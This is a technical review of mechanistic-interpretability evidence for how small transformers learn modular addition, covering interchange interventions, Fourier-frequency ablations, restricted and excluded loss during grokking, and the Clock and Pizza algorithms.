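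Fuentes and colleagues see no conflict with the original algorithm, because it concerns the 113 actual numbers and not the points between them. This defense is fair but partial, since the equations imply that S_k doesn't depend on the other frequencies, and removing them should make no difference. One plausible explanation is that the neurons need the rest of the embedding to keep them in their usual working range. The single-frequency inputs lack the other waves and the constant part of the embedding, and ReLU neurons are sensitive to such shifts in their input. On ordinary inputs, the same dot products follow the sum closely, with an FVE of 93% to 98%. The causal model may therefore describe the network well on the inputs it normally receives but give the wrong mechanism for S_k in isolation.

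*Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (2024) also swapped circular representations in large language models as they solved modular arithmetic problems. The experiment changed the circular part of one input's representation and set the rest of that representation to its average. In early layers, this had almost the same effect as replacing the whole layer. This shows that the models use the circle, but because the experiment changed the circle as a whole, it doesn't show whether each frequency contributes separately.

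### Intermediates that are present but not used

A good fit between an activation and a predicted quantity can still mislead. Darade and Thorat (2026), in *Represented Is Not Computed*, trained transformers on another arithmetic task with obvious intermediate steps. The input is a number N below 1,000, a base B from 2 to 30 and a digit position D. The network has to give the digit of N at that position in base B, which is

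⌊N / B^D⌋ mod B,

where the brackets mean rounding down. For example, 255 is 15 × 16 + 15, so its digit at position 1 in base 16 is 15. The formula suggests an algorithm that computes B^D, divides N by it, rounds down and takes the remainder.

Three ten-layer networks averaged 99.83% accuracy on combinations of N and B that were not in the training data. Darade and Thorat then fitted linear regressions from the activations to each intermediate quantity. At the position that holds D, the regressions recovered B^D almost perfectly and explained 96% of the variance in the rounded quotient. By the standard of fits alone, the algorithm looks right. (The same regressions also did fairly well on untrained networks, which is a warning sign.)

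To find out what the output positions read from the D position, the researchers replaced the information passing along that route with information from a second prompt. Suppose the original prompt has N = 255, B = 16 and D = 1, and the second differs only in having N = 100. The quotient, rounded down, is 15 for the first prompt and 6 for the second. If the output positions read the quotient from the D position, the answer should change from 15 to 6.

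Replacing the information with that from a prompt with a different N or B never changed the answer. When the second prompt had a different D, the network switched to that prompt's answer 99.84% of the time. So the output positions take D itself from this route, even though the quotient is also available there. Darade and Thorat limit this claim to the route they tested. They did not analyze the computation at the output positions, where the network could still carry out some version of the formula.

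A regression finds whatever direction best recovers a quantity, whether or not the network uses it. For modular addition, S_k is less exposed to this problem than the quotient was, because the directions u_k and v_k come from the network's neuron-logit map. A_k and B_k are more exposed, since the embedding contains a sixth frequency that the network uses little.

### One variable or five

A successful swap may support a simpler causal model just as well. Geiger and colleagues describe three operations for simplifying a causal model: dropping variables, merging several variables into one, and merging values of a variable. Here, we can drop A_k and B_k and merge the five S_k into a single variable s. The resulting model computes s = a + b modulo 113 and outputs s.

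Because 113 is prime, any single S_k determines the sum. On an ordinary run, all five S_k therefore correspond to the same sum, and they take only 113 of roughly 18 billion possible combinations. The one-variable model covers those 113. It correctly predicts that copying over all five S_k changes the answer from 7 to 57, so this full swap cannot distinguish the Fourier algorithm from any other way of computing the sum. Neither can copying all 512 neuron activations from one input to another. Copying only some of the S_k creates a combination that no input produces, and the one-variable model makes no prediction about it.

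The two models are compatible. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) points out that an interpretation can itself be interpreted. If the model with five S_k is right, so is the model with one s, but the converse does not hold.

Some choices are hard to test even with swaps. The single variable could hold the ordinary sum, 120, which is wrapped to 7 later, or it could hold 7 from the start. In a network that only does addition modulo 113, both versions predict the same output after every swap. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) could separate them in the language model Llama-3.1-8B because that model also does other kinds of arithmetic. The researchers moved activations from the question "What is six months after August?" into a plain addition problem. The model tended to answer 14, which is 6 + 8 without wrapping. Across all transfers of this kind, it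 gave the predicted sum in over 60% of cases, counting answers exactly 100 too high as matches.

The equation for S_k also doesn't specify how the network computes S_k. In a causal model, a mechanism is just a function, so a lookup table and a multiplication count as the same mechanism if they always return the same values. To claim that the network multiplies, one would have to add the four products, such as cos(w_k a) cos(w_k b), as variables and specify where each is located in the network.

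### When the alignment does the work

The test is informative only if there is some limit on how the variables can be aligned with the network. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that if the alignment can be any invertible function of a layer's activations, every algorithm that solves a task is an abstraction of every network that solves it, in the sense that every interchange produces the output the algorithm predicts.

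The theorem also requires that the possible inputs be countable and that the network have enough room to hold the algorithm's variables in the right order. At every layer, different inputs must produce different activations, and each possible output must be reachable from some setting of the activations. Most of these conditions are easy to satisfy, but the network of He and colleagues fails the one about different inputs, because 3 + 4 and 4 + 3 produce identical activations in it.

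Because the activations identify the input, a flexible enough alignment function can recover the input from them, calculate the algorithm's intermediate values, and put those values in separate coordinates. After a swap, it can turn the new combination of values into activations that happen to produce the required answer, so the alignment itself performs the algorithm's computation.

Sutter and colleagues found that this also happens in practice. One of their tasks is a numerical version of the puzzle about matching shapes. They trained alignments of varying flexibility to make the interchanges succeed, then measured interchange intervention accuracy on new examples. With the most flexible alignments, accuracy exceeded 80% on a network with random weights. On a language task of choosing between two names, it reached 100% for randomly initialized models. Linear alignments came close to 100%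 only for a fully trained model.

The theorem guarantees that a suitable alignment exists, but training may not find it. Even with the flexible alignments, accuracy stayed near 50% for another algorithm on the matching task, which copies the first item and does everything else in one step.

The alignment proposed here for S_k is much more constrained. It is linear and uses ten directions that come from W_L before anyone runs a swap, so it has no free parameters to tune until the swaps succeed. A researcher who instead trained an alignment to find S_k earlier in the network would lose this protection. It would then be important to check that the same search fails on an untrained network.

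## Removing frequencies from the trained network

Nanda and colleagues tested their algorithm by ablation. They deleted parts of the trained network, or replaced them with the formulas meant to describe them, and measured the loss again.

### The ablations and their losses

| Change to the main network | Test loss |
|---|---|
| None | 2.41 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Replace 433 neurons with their polynomials | 2.48 × 10⁻⁷ |
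| Keep only the a + b terms in the neurons | 5.54 × 10⁻⁸ |
| Keep only the ten W_L directions of the activations | 1.19 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Remove the ten W_L directions from the activations | 5.27 |
| Delete all but the key frequencies from the logits | 7.24 × 10⁻⁸ |
| Replace the logits with five fitted cosines | 4.7 × 10⁻⁸ |
| Replace the curve in the attention heads with a straight line | 2.12 × 10⁻⁷ |

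A nine-term polynomial in one frequency describes the activation of 433 of the 512 neurons well. Nanda and colleagues replaced each of these activations with the value of its polynomial and left the other 79 neurons alone. The loss rose by 3% and accuracy did not change, so the part of the activations that the polynomials miss matters little for the answer.

They then removed much more from the neurons' activations, keeping only the terms that follow cos(w_k(a + b)) or sin(w_k(a + b)) at a key frequency. In the replication by Balcells, these terms account for only 10–20% of the variance in the activations. Even so, the loss fell by 77%.

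In the third test, projecting the 512 activations onto the ten directions that W_L uses halved the loss. Removing only those directions raised it to 5.27, worse than the 4.73 of uniform guessing.

The researchers took the two-dimensional Fourier transform of the logits over all 12,769 addition questions, set some components to zero, and measured the resulting loss. Deleting any of the five key frequencies raised the loss significantly, while deleting any of the other 51 did not. When they deleted all but 40 components, a number consistent with eight per key frequency (four single waves and four products), the loss fell by 70%. They had chosen the five frequencies from W_L, not by how much their removal raised the loss.

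The four networks with other random starting weights behaved the same way. Their test losses were between 2.05 × 10⁻⁷ and 2.33 × 10⁻⁷. Removing their key frequencies raised the losses to 6.5, 11, 6.7 and 6.8, and keeping only their key frequencies lowered them to between 5.5 × 10⁻⁸ and 6.2 × 10⁻⁸. The network with a loss of 11 was the only one with three key frequencies rather than four.

### The cost of losing one frequency

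Balcells measured the effect of removing each frequency by dropping its group of neurons, one group at a time. The network had the same five key frequencies and the same number of well-described neurons (433). The baseline there is 2.02 × 10⁻⁷ because it averages over all pairs, including the training pairs.

We can compare the results with the losses that the cosine formula predicts. Nanda and colleagues fitted coefficients to the dot products. Multiplying these by √(2/113), which scales each wave to unit length, gives wave heights in the logits of about 5.9, 5.6, 5.9, 8.9 and 8.5. Removing one wave and applying the softmax to the other four gives a predicted loss.

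| Frequency removed | Distance to the closest rivals | Lead of the right answer, in logits | Predicted loss | Measured loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 22 | 10.9 | 0.00008 | 0.00020 |
| 35 | 24 | 9.0 | 0.00027 | 0.00046 |
| 41 | 48 | 7.6 | 0.0011 | 0.0019 |
| 42 | 39 | 6.6 | 0.0028 | 0.0052 |
| 52 | 16 | 4.7 | 0.019 | 0.024 |

The formula predicts the correct order, and every prediction is within a factor of 2.5 of the measurement. This is decent evidence for the last two steps of the algorithm, and better evidence than the rise in loss alone. Removing frequency 52 raises the loss the most because it is the only frequency that gives low scores to the answers at distance 16. The match was unlikely to be exact, because the 79 neurons outside the five groups stayed in place and may carry some of the removed frequency.

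The loss increases by a factor of between about a thousand and over a hundred thousand, but in every row the right answer still has the highest probability on almost every question. When the network answers wrongly, the right answer has a probability of at most one half, so the loss on that question is at least ln 2, or 0.69. An average loss of 0.024 therefore means that at most 3.5% of the answers are wrong, and the loss of 0.0002 for frequency 14 means that at most 0.03% are.

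Nanda and colleagues call all five frequencies necessary, which is true for achieving the very low loss but much less so for producing correct answers. In *Low Rank and Sparse Fourier Structure in Recurrent Networks*, Rangamani (2025) found a similar pattern in recurrent networks, which read their inputs one after another. Those networks still performed well after losing any single frequency, but their performance degraded drastically as more were removed.

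### Editing activations and editing results

The ablations act at different places, and they are weaker as separate pieces of evidence than they may seem. Overwriting a neuron intervenes inside the network, because the new value still passes through the output matrices. Filtering the logits happens after the network has finished. It edits the full table of outputs for all 113 × 113 questions rather than a forward pass, which is the computation on a single question.

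The filter also helps the network by using its outputs on other pairs. Keeping only the a + b part of a logit, at all frequencies, means replacing it with its average over the 113 pairs that have the same sum. The filtered score for 50 + 70 therefore includes the network's outputs for 49 + 71, 48 + 72 and 110 other pairs. If the errors on these pairs are unrelated, averaging shrinks them by a factor of √113, or about 10.6. Applying the filter also requires grouping the pairs by their sums, which is the task the network was trained to do. *Flat Loss, Evolving Features* (2026) uses the same averaging to measure how much of a network's hidden activity depends on the sum alone.

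This probably explains much of the most dramatic result, which came when Balcells kept only the a + b terms of the five key frequencies in the logits. The loss fell to 1.05 × 10⁻⁹, about 1/190 of the baseline.

The same edit to the neurons sounds like an independent check, since it happens inside the network. However, everything from the neurons to the logits is linear, so filtering the activations over all questions and then applying W_L gives the same result as applying W_L and then filtering. Apart from constant terms and the bypass around the neurons, these two are one experiment. (Those exceptions presumably account for the gap between 1.05 × 10⁻⁹ and the 5.54 × 10⁻⁸ of Nanda and colleagues.)

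Projecting the activations onto ten directions uses only the weights and the activations on the current question, so it could run in an ordinary forward pass. However, the low rank of W_L made the result nearly certain in advance, which weakens the test.

Changing the attention heads is a more demanding test, because the altered values then pass through the ReLU. Each head computes a score for a and a score for b, and an S-shaped curve turns the difference into a share between 0 and 1. The algorithm doesn't need this curve to bend. A head can form products of waves by multiplying the information it copies by its share, if that share is a simple wave. Nanda and colleagues replaced the curve with its best straight-line fit, which explains 97.5% of the variance, and the loss fell by 12%. This supports their description of the attention weights, but it doesn't show which products the rest of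 the network depends on.

### What any correct network would pass

If a network's logits depend only on a + b, most of their 12,769 Fourier components must be zero whatever method it uses, so deleting 12,729 of them without harm is less remarkable than it sounds. At most 225 can be non-zero: the constant and four products at each of the 56 frequencies. These products must also combine into waves in a + b, which reduces the degrees of freedom further. *Flat Loss, Evolving Features* points out that the functions of the sum that average to zero span only P − 1 dimensions, which is 112 here.

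A comparison with a lookup table shows how much the step from 56 frequencies to five adds. Suppose the table gives the right answer a logit of H and every other answer a logit of 0. Its logits can be written as

(H/113) × [1 + 2 Σ_k cos(w_k(a + b − c))],

where the sum runs over all 56 frequencies, each with the same height. To match the main network's loss, H has to be about 20, which makes each wave only 0.35 high.

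The lookup table reacts to the ablations quite differently. Deleting one frequency raises its loss by about half, compared with a factor of a thousand or more for a key frequency of the main network. Keeping only frequencies 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52 leaves it with a loss of about 3.1, while the main network improves. The ablations thus rule out a network whose outputs spread evenly over all frequencies. (Accuracy would not have revealed the difference, since the right answer still has the highest score in the filtered lookup table.)

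A network can learn an arithmetic task and still fail this test. *Towards Empirical Interpretation of Internal Circuits and Properties in Grokked Transformers* (2024) repeated the logit ablations for several modular operations. For addition, the restricted loss (the loss with only the key frequencies kept) was about 5 × 10⁻⁸, and the other frequencies had a negligible effect. For subtraction, the restricted loss was 0.71, far above the loss of the intact network. Deleting some of the non-key frequencies also increased the loss, so a short list of large frequencies was not a sufficient description of that network.

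### What a lower loss means

Several of the ablations improved the network. Nanda and colleagues take this as confirmation that the network's answers come from the sine and cosine terms. Filtering the neurons lowered the loss from 2.02 to 1.87 × 10⁻⁷, but Balcells writes more cautiously that this result "fails to disprove" the hypothesis that only the key frequencies matter. A rise in loss would have meant that the discarded components were useful.

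Replacing the logits with five cosines lowers the loss from 2.41 × 10⁻⁷ to 4.7 × 10⁻⁸. This shows that the removed part was, on balance, noise for this task. It also shows that the simplified model differs from the trained one, because an exact description of the logits would have left the loss unchanged. Replacing the logits with a table of correct answers would also lower the loss, to almost zero, without teaching us anything about the network.

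The percentages also make these improvements look larger than they are. A 70% reduction in loss means the right answer's lead, already more than 15 logits, grew by about 1.2. Multiplying all the logits by 1.1 would cut the loss by around 80% without changing the method. Nanda and Lieberum note that doubling the final matrix always lowers the loss of a network that gets every answer right.

Such small losses are hard to measure accurately in single-precision arithmetic. Nanda and Lieberum note that the smallest non-zero loss it can give on one question is 1.19 × 10⁻⁷, about half the main network's average loss, so their code converts the numbers to a higher precision before calculating the loss.

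A formula can keep all the right answers and still describe the logits poorly. In *Grokking Can Be Steered*, cosines in a + b − c explained only about half of the variance in the logits of networks trained with the standard learning rule on addition modulo 31, yet the fitted formula alone classified every held-out pair correctly. To judge how faithful an explanation is, we would also want to know whether the simplified model has low confidence on the same inputs as the original, which an average loss does not show.

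### Losses worse than guessing

A loss above 4.73 might suggest that what remains after an ablation actively points to wrong answers. Random leftovers are enough. If the remaining logits scatter around their average with standard deviation s, and the scatter has nothing to do with the right answer, the average loss is roughly

ln 113 + s²/2,

as long as s is small and the scatter is roughly bell-shaped. A loss of 5.27 needs an s of only about 1. The four other networks would need a scatter of a few logits to reach losses of 6.5 to 11. These results show that the key frequencies carried nearly all the useful information in the logits, and the excess over 4.73 adds nothing to that.

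Deleting something that carries no information about the numbers being added can still cause a large loss. The main network has a bypass around the attention heads as well as the one around the neurons. At the position where the network gives its answer, the bypass around the attention heads carries only the vector for the equals sign and its position, which is the same for every pair of numbers. When Nanda and colleagues set this vector to zero, the loss jumped to 19.1, presumably because the vector is a fixed offset that keeps the neurons in their normal range. Replacing it with its average would have changed nothing, because it never varies.

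When Balcells removed the group of 79 neurons that fit no single frequency well, the loss rose from 1.87 × 10⁻⁷ to 1.12 × 10⁻⁶, which suggests that they help slightly. In some of the networks in *Grokking Can Be Steered*, between 20 and 50 neurons were active on every input and added a constant offset to the logits. Setting their activations to zero looked very damaging, but replacing them with their averages changed test accuracy by at most 0.003.

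This objection applies less to the key-frequency results, because a wave in a + b averages to zero over all questions, so deleting it doesn't remove a constant. We can be fairly confident that the main network's answers across all 12,769 possible questions depend on five frequencies read through ten directions, and that these are enough to answer correctly.

The frequency ablations don't show how the network gets from a and b to those ten numbers. They all take place after the ReLU, when the sums already exist, so a network that combines its inputs by a different algorithm at the same frequencies could give the same results.

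## Restricted and excluded loss during training

Ablating frequencies requires only a copy of the weights, so researchers can do it partway through training as well as at the end. Nanda and colleagues did this to track the Fourier algorithm as the main network learned it. They turned two of their ablations into progress measures, quantities that change smoothly before a sudden change in performance. Restricted loss measures how well the network does with the key frequencies alone, and excluded loss measures how well it does without them.

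### How to compute the two losses

1. Run the network on all 12,769 pairs. For each answer c, arrange its logits in a table with a down the side and b along the top.
2. Take the two-dimensional Fourier transform of each of the 113 tables.
3. For restricted loss, keep the constant term and the terms that make up cos(w_k(a + b)) and sin(w_k(a + b)) at the five key frequencies, and set everything else to zero. For excluded loss, set the key-frequency terms to zero and keep everything else.
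4. Transform the tables back into logits and compute the cross-entropy loss.

Restricted loss therefore keeps 21 terms per table: the constant, plus four products of waves at each of five frequencies. The count of 40 comes from the ablation of the finished network, which presumably kept the single waves too. The four products can form waves in a − b as well as in a + b, and it is unclear from the definition whether the filter removes the waves in a − b. A network that adds correctly has almost none of these, so this could only matter early in training.

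Nanda and colleagues compute excluded loss on the training pairs. They don't specify which pairs they use for restricted loss, but the choice hardly matters if the filter keeps only waves in a + b, because all pairs with the same sum then get the same logits.

Excluded loss uses training pairs because it is meant to measure how much of the network's performance comes from memorization. A network that has only memorized the training pairs would have high loss on other pairs with or without the key frequencies. On the training pairs, memorization should still work after the key frequencies are removed, because it is spread over many frequencies.

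A rough calculation supports this. Suppose a network is a pure lookup table for the 30% of pairs it was trained on, with a logit of 20 for the right answer and 0 for every other answer. The five key frequencies contribute only about 0.5 of the 20. Removing them raises the training loss from 2.3 × 10⁻⁷ to only about 4 × 10⁻⁷, whereas removing them from a network that relies on the Fourier algorithm raises the loss to chance level or above.

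Restricted loss averages over pairs with the same sum, which leaks a little information about the answers from training pairs to unseen ones. The pure lookup table would therefore have a restricted loss of about 4.2, compared with 4.73 for uniform guessing, even though it has no general method for modular addition.

Restricted loss also tends, by construction, to be lower than test loss. Cross-entropy is convex in the logits, so averaging the logits of several questions with the same right answer never gives a higher loss than the average of their separate losses. Keeping only the constant and every wave in a + b does this averaging, so it cannot raise the loss over the full table. A restricted loss somewhat below the test loss is therefore weak evidence of a circuit (the part of a network that carries out a particular computation), while a restricted loss far below 4 is much better evidence.

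### Three phases in the main run

Nanda and colleagues divide the main run into three phases, followed by a stable period.

| Measure | Memorization (epochs 0 to 1,400) | Circuit formation (1,400 to 9,400) | Cleanup (9,400 to 14,000) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training loss | Falls | Stays low | Stays low |
| Test loss | High | High | Drops suddenly |
| Excluded loss | Falls | Rises | Levels off |
| Restricted loss | High | Starts to fall | Keeps falling |

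During memorization, excluded loss falls along with training loss, so the network is fitting its examples without the frequencies it will use later. During circuit formation, training loss stays flat but excluded loss rises, because the network increasingly relies on the key frequencies and the Fourier algorithm for examples it had already memorized.

The sum of the squared weights falls smoothly during circuit formation and sharply during cleanup. The Gini coefficients of the embedding and of W_L, which measure how strongly a few frequencies dominate, stay fairly flat at first and rise steeply during cleanup.

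Nanda and colleagues also fitted the five cosines in a + b − c to the logits throughout training and found that the cosines' coefficients grew gradually. The four runs with other starting weights went through the same phases. All five runs finished memorizing at around epoch 1,400 but reached the later phases at different times.

### Why the jump comes late

The progress measures show the general circuit growing for about 8,000 epochs before test accuracy rises sharply at around epoch 10,000. Test loss does not reflect this growth. The measures suggest that the network learns the rule gradually, although the jump in accuracy makes the discovery look sudden. They are also evidence against Beren Millidge's 2022 suggestion that training might wander at random among weights that fit the training data until it reached some that generalized.

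On this account, test performance stays poor because the memorized part of the network adds noise to its answers on unseen pairs. We can check this by removing the noise. When Nanda and colleagues kept only the key frequencies at intermediate points in training, the accuracy of the filtered outputs improved before the network's own test accuracy did. This is stronger evidence than the order of the curves because it tests the effect of changing the outputs, although the leak between pairs with the same sum probably accounts for a little of the improvement.

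Weight decay seems to drive both of the later phases. Cross-entropy loss never reaches zero, so training keeps pushing the logits up while weight decay pushes the weights down. A lookup table needs more weight for every extra pair it stores, but the Fourier circuit needs the same total weight for any number of pairs. With enough training pairs, the circuit can therefore reach a given loss with smaller weights than a lookup table.

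The experiments broadly fit this explanation. In a run without weight decay, excluded loss did not rise, which suggests that no general circuit formed. More weight decay led to faster grokking. (The paper's text gives about 3,000 epochs for a setting of 0.3 and 20,000 for a setting of 3, which contradicts its own conclusion, so the two figures have probably been swapped.)

Dataset size also had the expected effect. With P = 53 there are few pairs to memorize, and networks generalized only after Nanda and colleagues raised the weight decay from 1 to 5. With P = 401, networks trained on 30% of the pairs generalized immediately.

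### Limits of the two measures

Nanda and colleagues chose the five key frequencies by looking at the finished network, so someone watching the run at epoch 3,000 would not have known which ones to keep. To avoid this problem, they suggest a variant of excluded loss that removes each of the 56 frequencies in turn and takes the highest resulting loss. They report that its curves look broadly similar to those of the original measure.

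The variant's values should be much lower, though. Balcells measured a loss of 0.024 or less after removing any one frequency from the finished main network, while removing all of them raises the loss above chance level. The variant also still requires knowing that the network uses Fourier frequencies, which is the harder thing to discover in an unfamiliar task.

Neither measure predicts when grokking will happen, and Nanda and colleagues acknowledge that they have no threshold for predicting it. A falling restricted loss shows that a general solution is developing, but the time from then until grokking varies between runs with the same settings.

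The measures also rely on memorization and the general algorithm occupying different parts of Fourier space. This separation holds quite well for a pure lookup table, as the 0.5 logits out of 20 suggest. A real network might memorize less evenly, for instance by reusing neurons that already carry a key frequency. Excluded loss would then rise partly because the filter damaged the memorized answers.

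### An unexplained gap for modular addition

In *A Toy Model of Universality*, Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023) extended the two measures to other finite groups, including groups of permutations. A group is a set with a rule for combining its elements, and modular addition gives the simplest kind, a cyclic group. They trained four transformers and four networks without attention on two cyclic groups, and found restricted losses far above the test losses.

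| Network | Modulus | Mean test loss | Mean restricted loss | Range of restricted loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 113 | 2.67 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.0212 | 0.008 to 0.040 |
| Transformer | 118 | 1.73 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.255 | 0.0016 to 1.01 |
| No attention | 113 | 1.63 × 10⁻⁵ | 0.0069 | 0.000002 to 0.0098 |
| No attention | 118 | 5.39 × 10⁻⁶ | 0.0036 | 0.000004 to 0.0079 |

The losses vary widely between runs. One transformer's loss of 1.01 accounts for nearly all of the 0.255 average, and the other three transformers stayed below 0.0032. Two of the eight networks without attention show no gap. A loss of 0.0212 is compatible with at least 96% correct answers, but it is about 80,000 times the test loss, which is hard to reconcile with the conclusion that restricting a network to these terms leaves its performance intact. Chughtai and colleagues do not explain the gap.

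The transformers are unlikely to be the cause. They have the same design as the main network, and in all five runs by Nanda and colleagues, keeping only the key frequencies lowered the loss. *Towards Empirical Interpretation of Internal Circuits and Properties in Grokked Transformers* also reports a low restricted loss for addition, with P = 97. Both teams filtered the logits, whereas Chughtai and colleagues filtered the neuron activations and then computed logits from them.

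Where the filter is applied shouldn't matter much by itself, since everything after the neurons is linear. The bypass around the neurons can't be the general explanation, because the networks without attention don't have one. Because averaging over pairs with the same sum cannot raise the loss, the filter must have removed something useful that depends on the sum, removed a useful constant, or failed in some other way.

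Weak frequencies are unlikely to be the missing part, because Chughtai and colleagues left out only frequencies whose correlation with the logits was 0.005 or lower. The constants are more plausible, because Nanda and colleagues keep the constant term in restricted loss, while Chughtai and colleagues subtract each neuron's average activation before their analysis. But the constants would then have to matter for cyclic groups and hardly at all for permutation groups, where the gap mostly disappears.

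The method may also have a numerical problem specific to cyclic groups. It describes each frequency by a 2 × 2 rotation matrix and turns the matrix's four entries into perpendicular directions. In a cyclic group, those entries are a cosine and a sine, each appearing twice, ignoring sign. A standard routine applied to all four would produce two extra directions unrelated to the sum. It is unclear whether these could have so large an effect, and a few transformers trained on other groups show a gap too. Until someone reruns the measurement with the constants restored and the duplicates removed, these figures are weak evidence for or against the Fourier algorithm.

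### Measures for other modular operations

Restricted loss transfers poorly to subtraction, as the failed ablation on that task showed. *Towards Empirical Interpretation* splits the logits of the subtraction network into key frequencies, other frequencies and a remainder. Removing the other frequencies raised the loss only from 1.3 × 10⁻⁷ to 5.3 × 10⁻⁶, but removing the remainder raised it to 0.56. The remainder probably contains a constant or some waves that the filter should have kept, because a filter that kept the constant and every wave in a − b could not have raised the loss this much in a network that subtracts correctly.

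The same work proposes two measures that need neither a list of key frequencies nor a filter on the outputs. They describe the shape of the spectrum of a weight matrix such as the embedding:

- **Fourier frequency density** is the share of waves whose size is more than half that of the largest wave of the same type, with sines and cosines compared separately. It is low when a few frequencies dominate.
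- **Fourier coefficient ratio** takes the sizes of the sine and the cosine at each frequency, divides the smaller by the larger, and averages the results. It is low when one type dominates the other.

In transformers trained with P = 97, density fell during grokking for addition and subtraction, while the ratio stayed high. For multiplication, density stayed at 1 and the ratio fell. Both fell for ab + b. For a² + ab + b², the network didn't generalize from 30% of the pairs, and density didn't change.

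Restricted and excluded loss track grokking on several tasks, but using them requires knowing which of the two to watch. Part of the difference between addition and multiplication comes from the order of the numbers, since Nguyen found a sparse spectrum for multiplication after sorting the numbers by exponent.

The timing also depends on the cut-off. With a cut-off below one half, density started to fall only after test accuracy had reached 100% on some tasks, and with a higher one it fell too early. The researchers chose one half after seeing these results, so the close match between density and accuracy is partly due to tuning. Unlike restricted loss, both measures are computed only from the weights, so they can't show whether the network uses the frequencies they detect.

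### Recovering the rule from networks that fail

Computing restricted loss removes the noise from a network's outputs, whereas Swaroop (2026), in *Latent Algorithmic Structure Precedes Grokking*, removed it from the weights. The networks had one layer of 256 ReLU neurons and no attention, and they learned addition modulo 97 from 30% of the input pairs. In some runs, Swaroop replaced up to 30% of the training labels with random wrong answers.

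Each neuron has three lists of weights: one for a, one for b and one for the possible answers c. In the fully trained networks, the first two lists were close to square waves, which jump between a high and a low value. The third had the same main frequency. A wave's phase is the angle that fixes where it peaks, and the phases followed a simple rule:

output phase = phase for a + phase for b,

up to whole turns.

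The extraction method finds the strongest frequency in the neuron's weights for a and reads off a phase from each of the three lists. It then replaces the original weights with ideal waves of height 1, with square waves for the inputs and a cosine for the output. It does this for all 256 neurons and sets the biases to zero, with no further training.

To see why the new network can add, take a neuron of frequency k that obeys the phase rule. Its ReLU lets a signal through only when both square waves are high, and the neuron then adds a cosine over the answers. Averaged over all possible phases, its contribution to the logit of c is

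(2/π²) cos(w_k(a + b − c)),

which is the wave that the Fourier algorithm calls for. A single neuron is very noisy, with a spread more than three times its average contribution to the right answer, but the noise shrinks relative to the signal as more neurons are added together. Networks that Swaroop built from scratch with random phases got 7% of answers right with 16 neurons and 98.5% with 256.

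| Network | Labels changed | Original accuracy on unseen pairs | Accuracy after extraction |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of training | 0% | 99.98% | 99.9% |
| End of training | 30% | 0.40% | 95.8% |
| First reaching 99% training accuracy | 0% | 0.00% | 85.2% |
| First reaching 99% training accuracy | 30% | 0.10% | 67.6% |

All figures are averages over 15 runs. The most striking result, the rise from 0.40% to 95.8%, comes from networks at the end of training on corrupted labels. It shows that a general circuit can develop and remain hidden under memorized errors, but it provides little evidence about the period before grokking. The rise from 0.00% to 85.2% is more relevant to that period because it comes from networks that were trained on clean labels and had only just memorized their examples.

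Swaroop concludes that grokking sharpens an algorithm already present in the network. The extraction clearly finds something, since applying it to random weights gives only about 1% accuracy, chance level for 97 answers. But "algorithm" seems too strong for what the network contains at this stage. None of its neurons met Swaroop's criterion for periodic structure, and their average score was no higher than that of random numbers. In a smaller set of runs, the three weight lists shared a main frequency in 16% of neurons, compared with 95% at the end of training.

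The extraction adds much of what the network is missing by giving every neuron a clean wave, a single frequency and the same strength. When Swaroop kept the learned strengths and biases, which made the rebuilt network closer to the original, accuracy at the early stage dropped from 85% to 55%.

A suitable decoder could also work out the rule for addition from a record of about 2,800 correct sums. Some of the 85% may therefore come from traces of the memorized examples rather than from an early version of the circuit. A control with random weights can't rule this out because it contains no memorized sums. A better control would be a network that had memorized an equally large table with no underlying rule.

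This also explains how the early result is compatible with the high restricted loss that Nanda and colleagues found during memorization. Restricted loss keeps each wave at its strength in the outputs, so faint waves barely lower it, whereas the extraction raises every wave to full strength. The networks also differ. The main transformer relies on five frequencies, while Swaroop's networks spread their neurons over nearly all frequencies.

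## Networks with the same frequencies and a different computation

Filtering the logits by frequency doesn't show how a network combined its two inputs. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) found networks that add perfectly and place the numbers on the same kind of circles as the main network, but seem to do so without multiplying. Zhong and colleagues called this method the Pizza algorithm, and renamed the Fourier multiplication of Nanda and colleagues the Clock algorithm.

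"The Clock and the Pizza" trains one-layer transformers on 80% of the pairs, with P = 59. One of its two main examples has standard attention, so the amount each head takes from a position depends on the inputs. The other has constant attention, where every head takes the same amount from both positions. The neurons in that network receive little more than the sum of the two embeddings, so the attention heads cannot multiply one input by the other.

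### Two ways to add on a circle

Both algorithms first place a and b on a circle, at the points A_k and B_k of the causal model. Clock then multiplies their coordinates to get the point for a + b, and compares it with the point for each answer c. Its logit at one frequency is

cos(w_k(a + b − c)).

Pizza replaces the multiplication with an average and an absolute value:

1. Take the midpoint of A_k and B_k. By a school identity, it equals cos(w_k(a − b)/2) times the point at angle w_k(a + b)/2.
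2. Double the angle of the midpoint, using absolute values. This gives |cos(w_k(a − b)/2)| times the point for a + b.
3. Compare the result with the point for each answer c, as Clock does.

A clock face shows why the angle needs doubling. The 2 is at 60° and the 3 is at 90°, so their midpoint is at 75°. The 11 is at 330° and the 6 is at 180°, so their midpoint is at 255°, on the same line through the center but on the other side. Both pairs add up to 5 on the clock, and doubling either midpoint's angle gives 150°, where the 5 is. In general, the midpoints of all pairs with the same sum lie on one line through the center. The points closest to that line form two opposite slices, which give the algorithm its name.

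For the doubling, let x and y be the coordinates of the midpoint and t its angle. Then |x| − |y| is the length of the midpoint times |cos t| − |sin t|, which stays within 0.17 of cos 2t. Repeating this with the axes turned by 45° gives the sine. ReLU neurons can do this easily, because |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). The resulting logit is

|cos(w_k(a − b)/2)| cos(w_k(a + b − c)).

It peaks in the same place as the Clock logit, but the height of the wave depends on how far apart the two inputs are.

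### Numbers on opposite sides of the circle

The Pizza algorithm is less reliable when the two inputs are opposite each other on the circle. On a clock face, the midpoint of 1 and 7 is the center, as is the midpoint of 2 and 8, so the midpoint can't distinguish their sums, 8 and 10. With an odd modulus no two numbers are exactly opposite, but at P = 59 the height of the formula's peak drops to 0.027 for the pairs closest to opposite. The formula still ranks the right answer first, but by so little that slight noise elsewhere in the network can put a wrong answer first.

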